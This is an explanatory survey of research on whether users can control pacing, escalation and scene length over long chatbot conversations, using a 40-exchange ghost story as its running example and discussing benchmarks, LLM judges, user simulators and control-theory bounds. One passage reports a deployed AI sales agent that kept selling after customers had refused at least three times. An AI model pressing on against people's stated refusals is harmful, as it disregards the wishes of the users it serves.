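# Can users steer pacing, escalation and scene length in long conversations with language models?

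## Properties that exist only across many turns

A chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers one message at a time. Many requests concern a single reply, such as asking for a shorter answer, a friendlier tone or no bullet points, but others concern the whole conversation. Someone writing a story with a chatbot may want the plot to move slowly, the tension to rise in small steps, or a scene to continue for a while before the characters leave the room. An exchange is one user message plus the model's reply, and a turn is either message alone. Pacing here means how much happens, in events or story time, per exchange. The escalation rate is how much a scored intensity, such as dread, conflict or intimacy, rises per exchange. Scene length is the number of exchanges between one change of place, time or situation and the next.

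It is unclear how far users can control pacing, escalation or scene length. Most tests of whether models follow instructions check rules that apply to every reply, so they give only indirect evidence about pacing. The researchers Julia Kieserman and Rosanna Bellini found two dominant uses of Character.AI, a platform where people create characters and talk to them: intimate roleplay and narrative exploration, according to NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*. Both uses unfold over many exchanges, so it is ordinary for users to want this control.

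### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model takes in text and continues it, one word or word fragment at a time. In a conversation, the software around the model assembles that text, starting with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator of the service usually writes, and then adding every message so far. The model produces one message in response. According to Meta's developer guide *Chat completion*, the model processes the full sequence on every request and has no built-in memory between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". A service can store the history so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still reads the previous 24 exchanges afresh to produce its reply at exchange 25.

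A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, Meta suggests either dropping the oldest messages while keeping the standing instructions, or replacing the conversation with a summary. Either can affect pacing a good deal. If a user asks for a slow story in the first message and the software later drops that message, the model can no longer read the request, though it could still read the same words in the system prompt. The record of how many exchanges have taken place may also be lost.

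Many recent models write out some reasoning before the visible reply, which could include a plan. Whether that reasoning reaches the next turn depends on the service. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which the messages carry over and the software discards the reasoning. Newer arrangements can keep it. OpenAI offers a setting that lets some models read their available reasoning from all earlier turns, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's code sends it back. So a model keeps a plan between turns only if the plan is written somewhere that the next request includes.

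In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host model that reads only the transcript cannot guarantee both that more than one word still fits and that its answers stay consistent with one word. Suppose two words fit the game so far. The model has the same probabilities over its next reply whichever word it "picked", but for some guess the rules require different replies for the two words. The researchers also tested models by splitting a game into branches, asking for the secret in one and proposing other fitting words in the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, but adding a private memory that the model updated at each turn restored consistency.

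A mystery has secrets of the same kind, such as who the ghost was in life. A requested pace is an easier case in one respect, because the user has stated it and the model can reread it. But the model has to work out again at every reply how far the story has progressed.

### A ghost story in forty exchanges

The example used throughout is a ghost story lasting 40 exchanges, in which the user wants to play the heir to an old house. Dread, on a scale from 1 to 9, should rise evenly from the first exchange to the last. The ghost must not be seen before exchange 30. Scenes should last about eight exchanges, which makes five scenes. Dread should therefore rise about one point every five exchanges, so the heir should be no more than uneasy when the first scene ends.

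Suppose one model delivers exactly this, and a second model produces a transcript with the same house, the same five scenes and equally good prose. The ghost stays out of sight until exchange 31 in both. But in the second transcript the footsteps start at exchange 3, the doors lock at exchange 6, and by exchange 10 the heir is in the dark cellar with something breathing beside her. Dread has already reached 9, which leaves no room for it to build over the remaining 30 exchanges.

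| Exchange | Dread in the even transcript | Dread in the rushed transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 3 | 9 |
| 20 | about 5 | 9 |
| 30 | about 7 | 9 |
| 40 | 9 | 9 |

An editor who saw only the cellar reply would find nothing wrong with it. It is frightening and well written, and a very similar reply could appear near the end of the even transcript. Every other reply in the rushed version is also fine on its own and as good as its counterpart, so the fault lies in the order and spacing of the replies.

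*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a deployed AI sales agent on a Chinese matchmaking platform. The study compared the AI's next message with the human agent's at 50 points in human sales conversations. The AI won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12. Over whole conversations, though, it averaged 1.6 out of 5 for pacing, meaning its judgement of when to advance and when to pause, against 2.4 for human agents. In six of ten AI conversations, the agent kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times. The whole-conversation samples are tiny and hardly comparable, since the five human conversations came from completed sales and the ten AI ones were chosen for high engagement. The size of the gap therefore means little, but the pattern matches the rushed ghost story, in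 that the AI did about as well as humans on single messages and worse on pacing across the conversation.

### Per-turn constraints and trajectory-level properties

A per-turn constraint is a rule that a reader can check in each reply alone. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,446 of them from real conversations, including "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". Their benchmark runs for 50 exchanges, but a judge marks each reply independently. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a user states a rule at some point, the rule stays in force, and the benchmark checks only the final reply. Both benchmarks use long conversations but test properties of single replies. A high score shows that a model still obeys a rule late in a conversation, but not whether it could follow an instruction to change its replies gradually over many turns.

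A trajectory-level property belongs to a whole conversation or a long stretch of it, not to any single reply. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that ends every message to a distressed user with a question. Each question looks attentive, but over a session they amount to a template that ignores how the user feels. Researchers have no settled vocabulary for such properties. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) defines a conversation's trajectory by its changes in tone, patterns of interaction, strategies and their order, and excludes topic. *StructFlowBench* (2025) separates constraints within a turn from structural constraints across turns. The structural constraints cover how a turn relates to earlier ones, for instance as a follow-up or a summary, but not pacing.

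The properties that users may want to steer fall into four kinds:

- Rates, such as the even climb of dread. Checking a rate takes scores from many exchanges.
- Durations, such as scenes of about eight exchanges. Checking one means finding where a scene starts and where it ends.
- Timings, such as no sight of the ghost before exchange 30. A checker needs the event and the number of the exchange in which it occurs.
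- Running totals, such as five clues by the end of the story or no more than two deaths. These need a tally.

Of these properties, timings are the most like per-turn constraints. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) gives every instruction a scope, which can be the whole session, the current turn, the next so many turns, or as long as some condition holds. Under this scheme, the ban on the ghost covers 29 exchanges and then expires. Anyone who knows the exchange number can check each reply against the ban.

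To a degree, one could treat dread the same way, by writing out 40 targets and checking each reply against its own. But somebody would have to draw up the schedule and keep count, which is the work the user hoped to hand over. The check would also be loose. If each reply may miss its target by a point either way, dread can stay level for nine exchanges and then jump by nearly two points, and every reply will still pass.

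### Tutors, practice clients and games

Tutoring has the same structure. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) sets out eight levels of help, from encouragement alone, through a leading question and pseudocode with gaps, to the full solution. A teacher who wants students to move through these levels slowly is asking for a rate of escalation across turns. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) instead has the tutor keep a running total of rounds of support, which can differ from the number of exchanges. A student who asks for help twice and then demands the finished text is on round three, but a question that the tutor can simply answer does not count as a round.

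Chatbots do not seem to ration help on their own. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analyses student conversations in which more than half of the model's replies gave a complete solution and fewer than 5% were prompts, hints or minimal answers. These are counts of single replies, so they do not measure pace directly, but a tutor that opens with the solution cannot then increase its help gradually.

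Trainee counsellors can practise on a model that plays the client. According to *PatientAct* (2026), a client that runs on a written profile alone discloses readily and resolves its problems within one session. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) criticises existing simulated clients for the same reason. A real client may talk freely about sleep but avoid childhood memories, and what they are willing to discuss changes as trust develops. A trainer wants the rate of disclosure to depend on how well the trainee does, which is harder to specify than a steady rate.

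*DiaryPlay* (2025) notes that commercial game authors often need something to happen only after a specific trigger. Some story systems instead base timing on the number of exchanges. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) describes one that adds no pressure before the fifth exchange. From the eighth, it requires a concrete change, such as a new location or a reveal, and from the fourteenth it steers toward a resolution. The designer has fixed the pace, so a player who wanted a long quiet stretch would be working against the software.

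### Judges, simulated users and preference training

Few researchers can afford to pay people to read thousands of 40-exchange stories, so they rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies or conversations against written criteria. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), for example, uses one to rate pacing over a whole role-play session. A chatbot gets the lowest mark if it repeatedly forces progress or stalls so long that the user must take over. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how much it reads. When Zhang and colleagues gave their judge whole sessions, its ranking of chatbots on interactive ability matched that of human annotators with an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.20 when it scored turn by turn. The comparison covered only five models and eight characters.

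A user simulator is a language model that plays the user, so that researchers can generate many long conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where each reply affects what the user writes next. Simulators are needed for the interactive kind. In a static test a model cannot rush the ghost story, because someone else wrote the first 29 exchanges. Simulators introduce their own distortion, though. If simulated clients are too compliant, simulated readers may also accept a pace that a person would resist.

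A chatbot acquires its habits through training. A language model first learns to predict text. In preference training, people or other AI models then compare replies and mark which they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score text, and further training adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring text. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. A reward can score either one reply given the conversation so far (a next-turn reward) or a complete conversation (a whole-conversation reward). Next-turn rewards need far less text per judgement, but it is hard to determine whether they can capture a preference about pace.

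### What steering requires

A conversation will escalate evenly only if the model keeps following the user's instruction to do so. Canaverde and colleagues gave models a single rule in the first message and found that the share of replies obeying it fell by 26% on average by the fiftieth exchange, with a smaller drop for the best model. Those rules applied to each reply separately. Models are probably no better at following a single opening request for gradual escalation, but the benchmark did not test this.

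To follow the path, the model also needs a roughly correct count of exchanges and a fair estimate of the current level of dread. If it follows the instruction but treats exchange 12 as exchange 25, it will write dread at a level of about 6 when the user asked for 3.

Finally, training must not work against the user's steering. If raters tend to prefer the more gripping of two replies, and dread makes a reply more gripping, preference training will push every reply slightly toward more dread. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that replies preferred individually can add up to a worse session. One response, in *CollabLLM* (2025), is to simulate how the conversation might continue and reward a reply for its later effects.

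Any one of these failures would be enough to produce the rushed transcript, and a reader could not tell which one from the transcript alone. Repeating the instruction may help a model that has lost track of it, and supplying the exchange number may help one that has miscounted, but neither removes a tendency toward intensity learned in training.

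## Measuring these properties and testing control over them

To test whether a user can steer a story, a researcher needs to measure what the user asked for and what the model delivered. The request is easy to measure if it contains numbers, such as dread rising from 1 to 9 over 40 exchanges. What the model delivered has to be measured from the transcript, usually by scoring every reply and computing one number from the series of scores.

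### Pacing as story time and as events

The literary theorist Gérard Genette used the word duration for the relation between how long events last inside a story and how much text the narrator gives them. Marginal Revolution's *Time Passages* (2023) contrasts James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a long novel about one day, with Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which covers two billion years in fewer words. In 2018 the literary scholar Ted Underwood and colleagues measured this relation using readers' estimates of how much time passes in about 1,000 passages of fiction. The average for 250 words had fallen from about a day in the 1700s to about an hour.

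Underwood (2023) later gave the task to a language model in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, and Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) reproduce the prompt in *Speak, Memory*. The model summarises the passage, reasons step by step about how much time it describes, converts the answer to minutes, repeats the number alone and states how certain it is. In one worked example, a detective gets up, drinks two cups of coffee, shaves, dresses and notices a car outside, which is estimated at 75 minutes. In the other, an old lady hunts for Tom Sawyer, which is estimated at three minutes.

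Chang and colleagues compared GPT-4's estimates with their own. The rank correlation was 0.50 for the tenth of books that GPT-4 had memorised best and 0.27 for the tenth it had memorised least, though the margin of error for the lower figure included zero. For the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were nearly equal (0.47 and 0.46). A correlation near 0.5 is enough to tell a slow batch of conversations from a fast one, but not to trust the estimate for any single reply. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may well do better. *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse* (Piper and Bagga, 2024) also found that models annotated time, setting and perspective with reasonable accuracy.

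Applied to a chatbot's replies, the method estimates how much story time each one covers. These estimates should be averaged as logarithms, because a single "a month later" can dominate an average of the raw minutes. Nine replies of five minutes and one of a month average three days in raw minutes, whereas averaging the logarithms gives about 12 minutes, much closer to the typical reply. The method also needs a rule for skipped time. The detective passage opens on "the next morning", and the worked answer leaves out the day before because the passage doesn't describe it. Under that rule, if one reply ends at dusk and the next begins at dawn, the night between them isn't counted.

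A second measure of pacing counts events. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the verbs and event nouns in chapters of literary fiction by their role in the story. An Impulse moves the story to a new stage, a Resonance fills out the current stage, and a Pause holds the story still to intensify the moment. At the start of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice considering whether to make a daisy chain is a Pause, and the White Rabbit running past is an Impulse. The chapters in the training set average 13 Impulses, 60 Resonances and 4 Pauses, so about one labelled event in six is an Impulse. The number of Impulses per exchange then measures pace.

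The two measures, event count and story time per exchange, can give conflicting results. In the rushed ghost story, the heir might hear footsteps, find the door locked and flee to the cellar within two minutes of story time, while a paragraph about a dull winter might cover months with few events. Someone who asks for a slower story probably wants fewer events per exchange. If the model describes each second more closely while the events keep coming, story time per exchange falls and the user is no better off. Event counts therefore seem the better guide to what users mean by pace, though they are hard to obtain. Agreement between Lu and colleagues' annotators was only 0.49 on the role of each event, against 0.76 on which event depends on which. When given the location of every event, GPT-5.2-pro scored 0.45 out of 1 at assigning the roles.

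Few ready-made tests exist for either measure. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) surveyed 78 benchmarks and estimated that they cover about 27% of the tasks involved in understanding a narrative. Its list of usable benchmarks has an entry for the order of events but none for duration. Another option is to ask experts. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) had them answer yes or no to whether a story compresses and stretches time in a balanced way. Across the paper's 14 tests of creative writing, the experts agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the language models of 2023 showed almost no correlation with them. But knowing whether experts find the pacing balanced is of limited use for steering, since a user may want a pace that an expert would call too slow.

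### Escalation, scene length and timing

For escalation, a judge gives each reply an intensity score sₜ, where t is the number of the exchange. The escalation rate is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores by least squares:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t̄ and s̄ are the averages of the exchange numbers and the scores. For the even ghost story, b is 8/39, or about 0.21 points per exchange. Tension can also be measured by how well a reader can guess the ending, but that measure doesn't match a request stated on a scale.

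The slope alone can be badly misleading. Suppose dread in the rushed transcript climbs steadily from 1 to 9 over the first ten exchanges and then stays there. The long flat stretch flattens the fitted line, so the rushed story ends up with a lower slope than the even one.

| Measure | Even transcript | Rushed transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Slope over all 40 exchanges | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Slope over the first 10 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
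| Average distance from the requested path | 0 | 3.0 points |

The slope is reliable only while the scores are below the top of the scale. If the user asked for a whole path, the scores' average distance from it is a better summary.

Measuring scene length requires a list of the exchanges where scenes begin. If scenes in the ghost story begin at exchanges 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, and the conversation ends at exchange 40, each scene is eight exchanges long. A judge who misses one boundary merges two scenes into one of 16, which raises the mean from 8 to 10. A false boundary in the middle of a scene lowers the mean to 6.7. The median stays at 8 in both cases, so it is the safer figure.

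The timing error is the number of the exchange in which the event occurs minus the number requested. If the user wants the ghost to appear at exchange 30 and it appears at 31, the error is +1. If the request is "not before exchange 30", only negative errors are violations. An event that never occurs has no timing error. A model that often omits the ghost could therefore score well on timing in a study that averages only the conversations in which the ghost appears, so the study should also report how often the event occurred.

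### Reachable and controllable outputs

These numbers describe what a model did, but they don't show whether the user could have gotten a different result. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system over time, to address this question.

They treat a dialogue as a control process. It starts from an opening text x₀. At each step the user supplies an input uₜ, and the model produces the next reply from everything so far:

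xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

A readout h then turns the reply into a measurement, yₜ = h(xₜ). The measurement can be as simple as the length of the text or as complicated as another model's score for formality.

The reachable set contains every value of yₜ that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. Because text comes in discrete pieces, a model may never produce a formality of exactly 0.333, so the researchers divide the range into N bins and accept any value within a tolerance γ. The controllable set contains the bins reachable from nearly all openings (at least a share 1 − α). If a chatbot can write a slow ghost story only when the opening is already quiet, slow stories are reachable from those openings but are not in the controllable set.

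Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues sample them and work out how many samples are enough. Consider a bin that a random input hits with probability p or more. The chance that m samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, and with N such bins the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that below a small number δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. A similar bound gives the number of openings, k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α), where ε limits how much the estimated controllable set may wrongly include and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. Neither bound assumes anything about the model's internals. What they do depend on is the inputs. A bin that no sample reached is probably out of reach for requests like the ones sampled, though a cleverer request might still get there.

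A model that can reach every level of a property may still not deliver the level requested, so calibration is measured separately from reach. For each opening, Cheng and colleagues compute the rank correlation and linear correlation between requested and delivered values, as well as the mean absolute error. Two of the image generators they tested could produce every level of colour saturation, yet the correlation between requested and delivered levels stayed below 0.1.

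### The formality experiments

The main language test asked three small models for a very short story at a given formality between 0 and 1. A neural scorer rated each reply. If the reply missed the target, the user's next message said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and produced values. This went on for up to five exchanges, which the paper calls turns. The tolerance was 0.1, and a value counted as controllable if 90% of openings could reach it.

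With the request alone, none of the three models was fully controllable within five exchanges, although the controllable set grew as feedback continued. With five worked examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth exchange, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Five examples and a single exchange gave wider control over Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B than five exchanges of feedback without examples, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated with examples, with a median error of 0.09.

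Feedback didn't reliably bring the models closer to the target, and they often overshot. In one dialogue, the user wanted 25.65% formality, and Qwen3-4B went from 12.27% to 25.24% after one correction. In another, the target was 96.31% and the first reply scored 99.72%. The miss was small, but four corrections stating its exact size did not help. The model told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and after the fourth correction "at once" again.

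Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the request without examples. The paper's text gives five exchanges for this comparison, but a figure caption gives one. The range of control widened with model size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. Success on one property did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B was fully controllable on formality with examples, but not on whether to produce an even or an odd number.

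These models are far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots, so the framework is more useful here than the scores, which are a poor guide to what users get today.

### From one reply to a stretch of conversation

GenCtrl scores individual replies, and its five exchanges are five attempts at the same target. A user who asks for slowly rising dread wants a different level in every reply, so the formality results are only indirect evidence about properties that develop across replies.

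The repair is fairly simple. The model's next reply already depends on the whole history in GenCtrl's equations, so one can define the state as the transcript so far and replace h(xₜ) with a readout over many replies:

y = H(x₁, x₂, …, x_T)

H can return the slope of the dread scores, the median scene length or the timing error of the ghost's appearance, with an extra bin for conversations in which the ghost never appears. The bounds still hold because they require only a finite number of bins, and the slope is limited when scores stay between 1 and 9.

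The number of replies needed rises sharply, since each sample is now a whole conversation. With slopes from 0 to 0.5 in ten bins, p, ε and δ′ at 0.05, and α at 0.1, the second bound gives 57 openings. For the combined guarantee to hold with about 90% confidence, δ has to be about 0.0009 for each opening, which requires 182 conversations from each. That is more than 10,000 conversations, or about 415,000 replies at 40 exchanges per conversation. A smaller study would have to use fewer bins or accept a weaker guarantee.

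The user's messages also followed a fixed template after the first request in the formality test, whereas in a story they describe a character's actions. An heir who runs straight to the cellar makes slow escalation harder for the model to deliver than one who stays in the library. A finding about reach therefore applies to the model paired with a certain kind of player.

Calibration applies directly to escalation. In an example with invented figures, users request three escalation rates, and the researcher measures the slope of dread over the first 15 exchanges, before it can reach the top of the scale.

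| Requested slope (invented) | Delivered slope (invented) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The delivered slopes are in the right order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, and the linear correlation is above 0.99. A researcher who reported only correlations would conclude that the user is in full control. But when the request rises by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40, the delivered slope rises by only 0.10. Fitting a line gives

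delivered ≈ 0.31 + 0.34 × requested

so the model responds to about a third of the difference asked for. The 0.31 is what the line predicts for a user who wants dread to stay level, and at that rate dread would climb from 1 to 9 in about 25 exchanges anyway. If the line held outside the tested range, a user who wanted a slope of 0.2 would have to request about −0.34, a story that grows calmer. A fitted line thus separates how strongly the model responds to the request from how far it escalates regardless, and a single average error would mix the two.

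### Errors in the judge's scores

Random errors in the judge's scores affect the estimated slope less in long conversations. If each score is off by about one point, independently of the others, the standard error of the slope is 0.014 over 40 exchanges but 0.11 over ten. An error of 0.11 is as large as the difference between requested slopes of 0.1 and 0.2, so slopes over short stretches need to be averaged over many conversations.

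Errors that depend on the preceding text do not average out. *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, the study that used a judge to rate pacing over whole role-play sessions, found such an error in ratings of quality. The researchers took replies that models had written after dull versions of a conversation and showed each one to the judge twice, once with the dull history and once with a polished one. The same replies averaged 4.30 out of 5 after the dull history and 3.85 after the polished one, apparently because they looked worse by comparison. If dread scores behave the same way, a judge would underrate a mildly frightening reply that follows a very frightening one. Scoring each reply without its history would avoid this, but the judge would then lack the context that makes some events frightening, such as finding a door open after the heir had locked it.

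Judges also differ from one another more over whole sessions than over single replies. In the same study, GPT-5.5 ranked 16 chatbots, and two other models rejudged a sample. Their rankings correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.89 and 0.84 on single replies, and at 0.70 and 0.53 on whole sessions. The sample held half as many sessions as replies, which may account for part of the drop. In another check, when a user had rated two replies in a session differently, a judge with a general rubric picked the one the user preferred about half the time, no better than chance. A rubric built from that user's past ratings raised the figure to 61%.

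Even so, session-level judging picks up differences that reply scores miss. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash both averaged 4.28 out of 5 for single replies, but scored 2.77 and 3.34 respectively for pacing. The pacing score reflects whether progress suited the user, so it can't replace a measured rate of progress. The whole-session rubrics of DynSess are also judgements of quality.

### Simulated users and borrowed histories

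*Beyond Borrowed Histories* also measured how much a fixed transcript affects the quality of a model's later replies. The researchers took five real conversations of more than 20 exchanges and wrote a polished and a degraded version of the character's side, leaving the user's messages and all plot events unchanged. Four models then continued the story from various depths. Compared with the original history, the polished one raised their average score by 0.21 points and the degraded one lowered it by 0.13. The gap between the two versions was largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.57, and smallest for GPT-5.1, at 0.10. Pace probably carries over as well, so a model that continues a slow ghost story might keep to a slow pace that it would not have set on its own.

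The alternative is a user simulator, but off-the-shelf language models often behave differently from real users. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated the customer in real customer-service conversations, counting a session as successful if the customer left contact details. Real customers did so in 51% of sessions. When general-purpose models played the customer, the rate ranged from 6% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 80% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Simulated users can thus be less willing to agree than real ones, yet still too cooperative in how they talk. Annotators flagged excessive cooperativeness in 81% to 86% of the dialogues from three untrained simulators, and in most of those dialogues the customer also gave too much information at once. In a ghost story, a simulated player like that might follow every hint as soon as it appears, and the chatbot would then seem to be rushing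 the story.

Both studies respond by training simulators on real people. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* had five volunteers write about 1,000 messages each while rating the replies, then trained one simulator per person. Each simulator learned when to leave as well as what to write, which matters for pacing because a bored user may quit. A judge then saw a real message beside a simulated one and had to pick the human's. An untrained model fooled the judge 0.2% of the time, a model with a written profile of the user 24%, and the trained simulators 56%, where 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. The test covers one message at a time, inside real histories, so it doesn't show that a simulated user would pace a whole story as the person would. The volunteers seemed to want different speeds, since one's rubric rewards concrete progress and another's rewards warmth that develops slowly.

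TRACER trains on the course of the whole conversation. Another model first scores the intent of each customer message from 0 to 5. The simulator learns to imitate real messages, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for ending at the same intent as the real customer and for following a similar path. Chen and colleagues compare paths with dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences in order but lets one point in either sequence pair with several in the other. A separate penalty applies if the conversations differ in length.

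This works well for sales. The trained simulator left contact details in 50.5% of sessions, close to the real rate. Annotators who tried to tell its dialogues from real ones were right 49.5% of the time, compared with more than 98% for dialogues from general-purpose models. But time warping can hide differences in timing, which a study of pacing needs to measure. Suppose a real customer's intent runs 1, 1, 1, 4 and the simulated customer's runs 1, 4, 4, 4. Warping pairs the ones with the one and the four with the fours without penalty, and the lengths are equal, so the simulator earns the full reward for its path even though its customer reaches 4 two messages early. A simulator for pacing research would need a reward that also penalises such shifts. Chen and colleagues also have not tested their simulator on open-ended social conversation.

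In the most important comparison, human role-players took the simulator's place and talked to seven sales assistants in 100 situations each. The ranking of the assistants by success was almost the same as with the simulator (a rank correlation of 0.955). But all seven succeeded more often with simulated customers, by 7 to 20 percentage points, though the simulated figures come from a larger set of situations. A simulator of this kind may be good enough to rank chatbots by how well they hold a slow pace. Calibration, however, depends on absolute values. If simulated players speed up every story by a similar amount, the line fitted to requested and delivered slopes will start too high even if its steepness is right.

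## Tests of instruction following over many turns

Several benchmarks measure how long models keep following an instruction, usually a constraint on each turn. Two of the most relevant seem to disagree. One shows a steep decline in compliance over 50 exchanges, while the other shows no decline between four and ten exchanges.

### Fifty exchanges under standing rules

The decline appears in the benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, which has 1,400 conversations of 50 exchanges each. A language model wrote a day's worth of questions for each of 200 invented people, and the researchers paired each series of questions with seven schedules of rules. The questions don't depend on earlier answers, but the tested model's replies stay in the history. The user never complains when the model breaks a rule. A reply passes only if it satisfies every rule in force at that point.

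The table gives the loss between the first and the fiftieth exchange, in percentage points, for five of the schedules.

| Schedule | Average loss over 11 models | Loss of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26 | 10.5 |
| Three rules from the start | 38 | 24 |
| One rule, with a second and third added at ten-exchange intervals | 65 | 40 |
| One rule, replaced every ten exchanges | 23 | 11.5 |
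| Random additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the only proprietary model in the test, performed best overall. GLM-4.7-Flash ranked lower overall even though it lost only 4.5 points with one rule. At the other end, the small Gemma3-4B lost 54.5 points.

The figure of 65 mixes the effect of a longer conversation with the effect of more rules, because it compares a reply under one rule with a reply under three. The same is true of the 63 that the paper gives for adding rules in sequence, which seems to average this schedule with a faster one. Still, adding rules gradually does seem to hurt performance, because once all three were in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. This is discouraging for storytellers, since people tend to add wishes as a story develops.

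Errors by the judge can't easily explain the decline. In a check, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of replies written to satisfy a rule and wrongly passed 0.7% of replies written to break one. It is given only the reply and the rule, so there is no obvious reason for it to become stricter as the conversation grows, and a constant error rate would make the measured decline slightly too small. The errors affect the absolute scores more. If they are independent across rules, a model that always obeyed three rules would pass all three only about 69% of the time.

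### Did the models still have the rule in front of them?

Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text once a conversation grows too long for the model, and they report that some models reached that limit. If the window dropped a rule and the model then broke it, the failure would not show whether models drift away from instructions they can still read.

Text exceeding the models' context limits probably accounts for little of the decline. The conversations averaged between 18,000 and 95,000 tokens (words or word fragments), depending on the model and schedule, while most of the models could process 128,000 to 256,000. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite can process more than a million tokens, yet it lost 10.5 points in conversations of about 34,000. Gemma3-27B lost 40 points in conversations of about 31,000. GPT-oss-120B is a possible exception. Its conversations under a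 single rule averaged 95,000 tokens, not counting its reasoning, with a standard deviation of about 50,000, so some must have approached or passed its limit.

The schedule of random additions and replacements gives a cleaner check because the rules in force are never more than 15 exchanges old, so the window should not have removed them. Models still lost 27 points on average, and GPT-oss-120B lost 41. Most of the decline therefore happened while the model could read the rule. These scores alone don't show why models became less likely to follow rules they could still read.

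### No decline between four and ten exchanges

*ComplexIF* has two sets of tasks. In the first, a program checks one to three precise rules of form after conversations of four to ten exchanges. In the second, language models judge looser instructions, such as keeping up a persona. Both sets score only the final reply. The earlier replies are fixed text that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when the researchers built the benchmark.

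The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule in 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Models passed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. But the share of individual rules they satisfied hardly changed, which suggests that tasks with more rules are harder mainly because they offer more chances to fail.

Neither length nor the number of exchanges since the user had stated a rule made a detectable difference. In one printed example of a failure, the user had asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 was plainly still following the rule in its final version but got one link wrong, ending a sentence with "sea" and beginning the next with "Sea-light".

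### Testing the explanations for the disagreement

The simplest explanation is the range of lengths. *ComplexIF* estimates that the share of models solving a task rises by 0.53 percentage points per extra exchange (standard error 0.46), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 1.4. The test with a single rule found a loss of 26 points over 49 steps, or 0.53 points per step if spread evenly. That is just outside the interval, so *ComplexIF* would probably have detected a decline of that size. The best model lost 10.5 points, or 0.21 per step, which is well inside the interval, so *ComplexIF* could have missed a decline that small.

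The low scores make a decline even harder to detect. Models solved only about a quarter of the tasks, so if they lost the same fraction of their score per exchange as in the longer test, the score would fall by only about 0.15 points per exchange. "No detectable effect" fairly describes the data, but it doesn't show that performance stays constant over ten exchanges, let alone 40.

A second explanation is that the tests differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In the 50-exchange test, a model that breaks a rule at exchange 12 has that reply in its context as a bad example at exchange 13. In ComplexIF, the earlier replies come from a strong model, and in the poem example they obey the rules stated so far. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Hy-MultiTurn*, using part of a Chinese benchmark. They gave 17 models three versions of the same conversations: one with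 the model's own earlier replies, one with replies by GPT-5.5, and one with only the user's messages.

| What the final reply required | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a fact the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Using the latest version of values that kept changing | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back an action whose conditions were unmet | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

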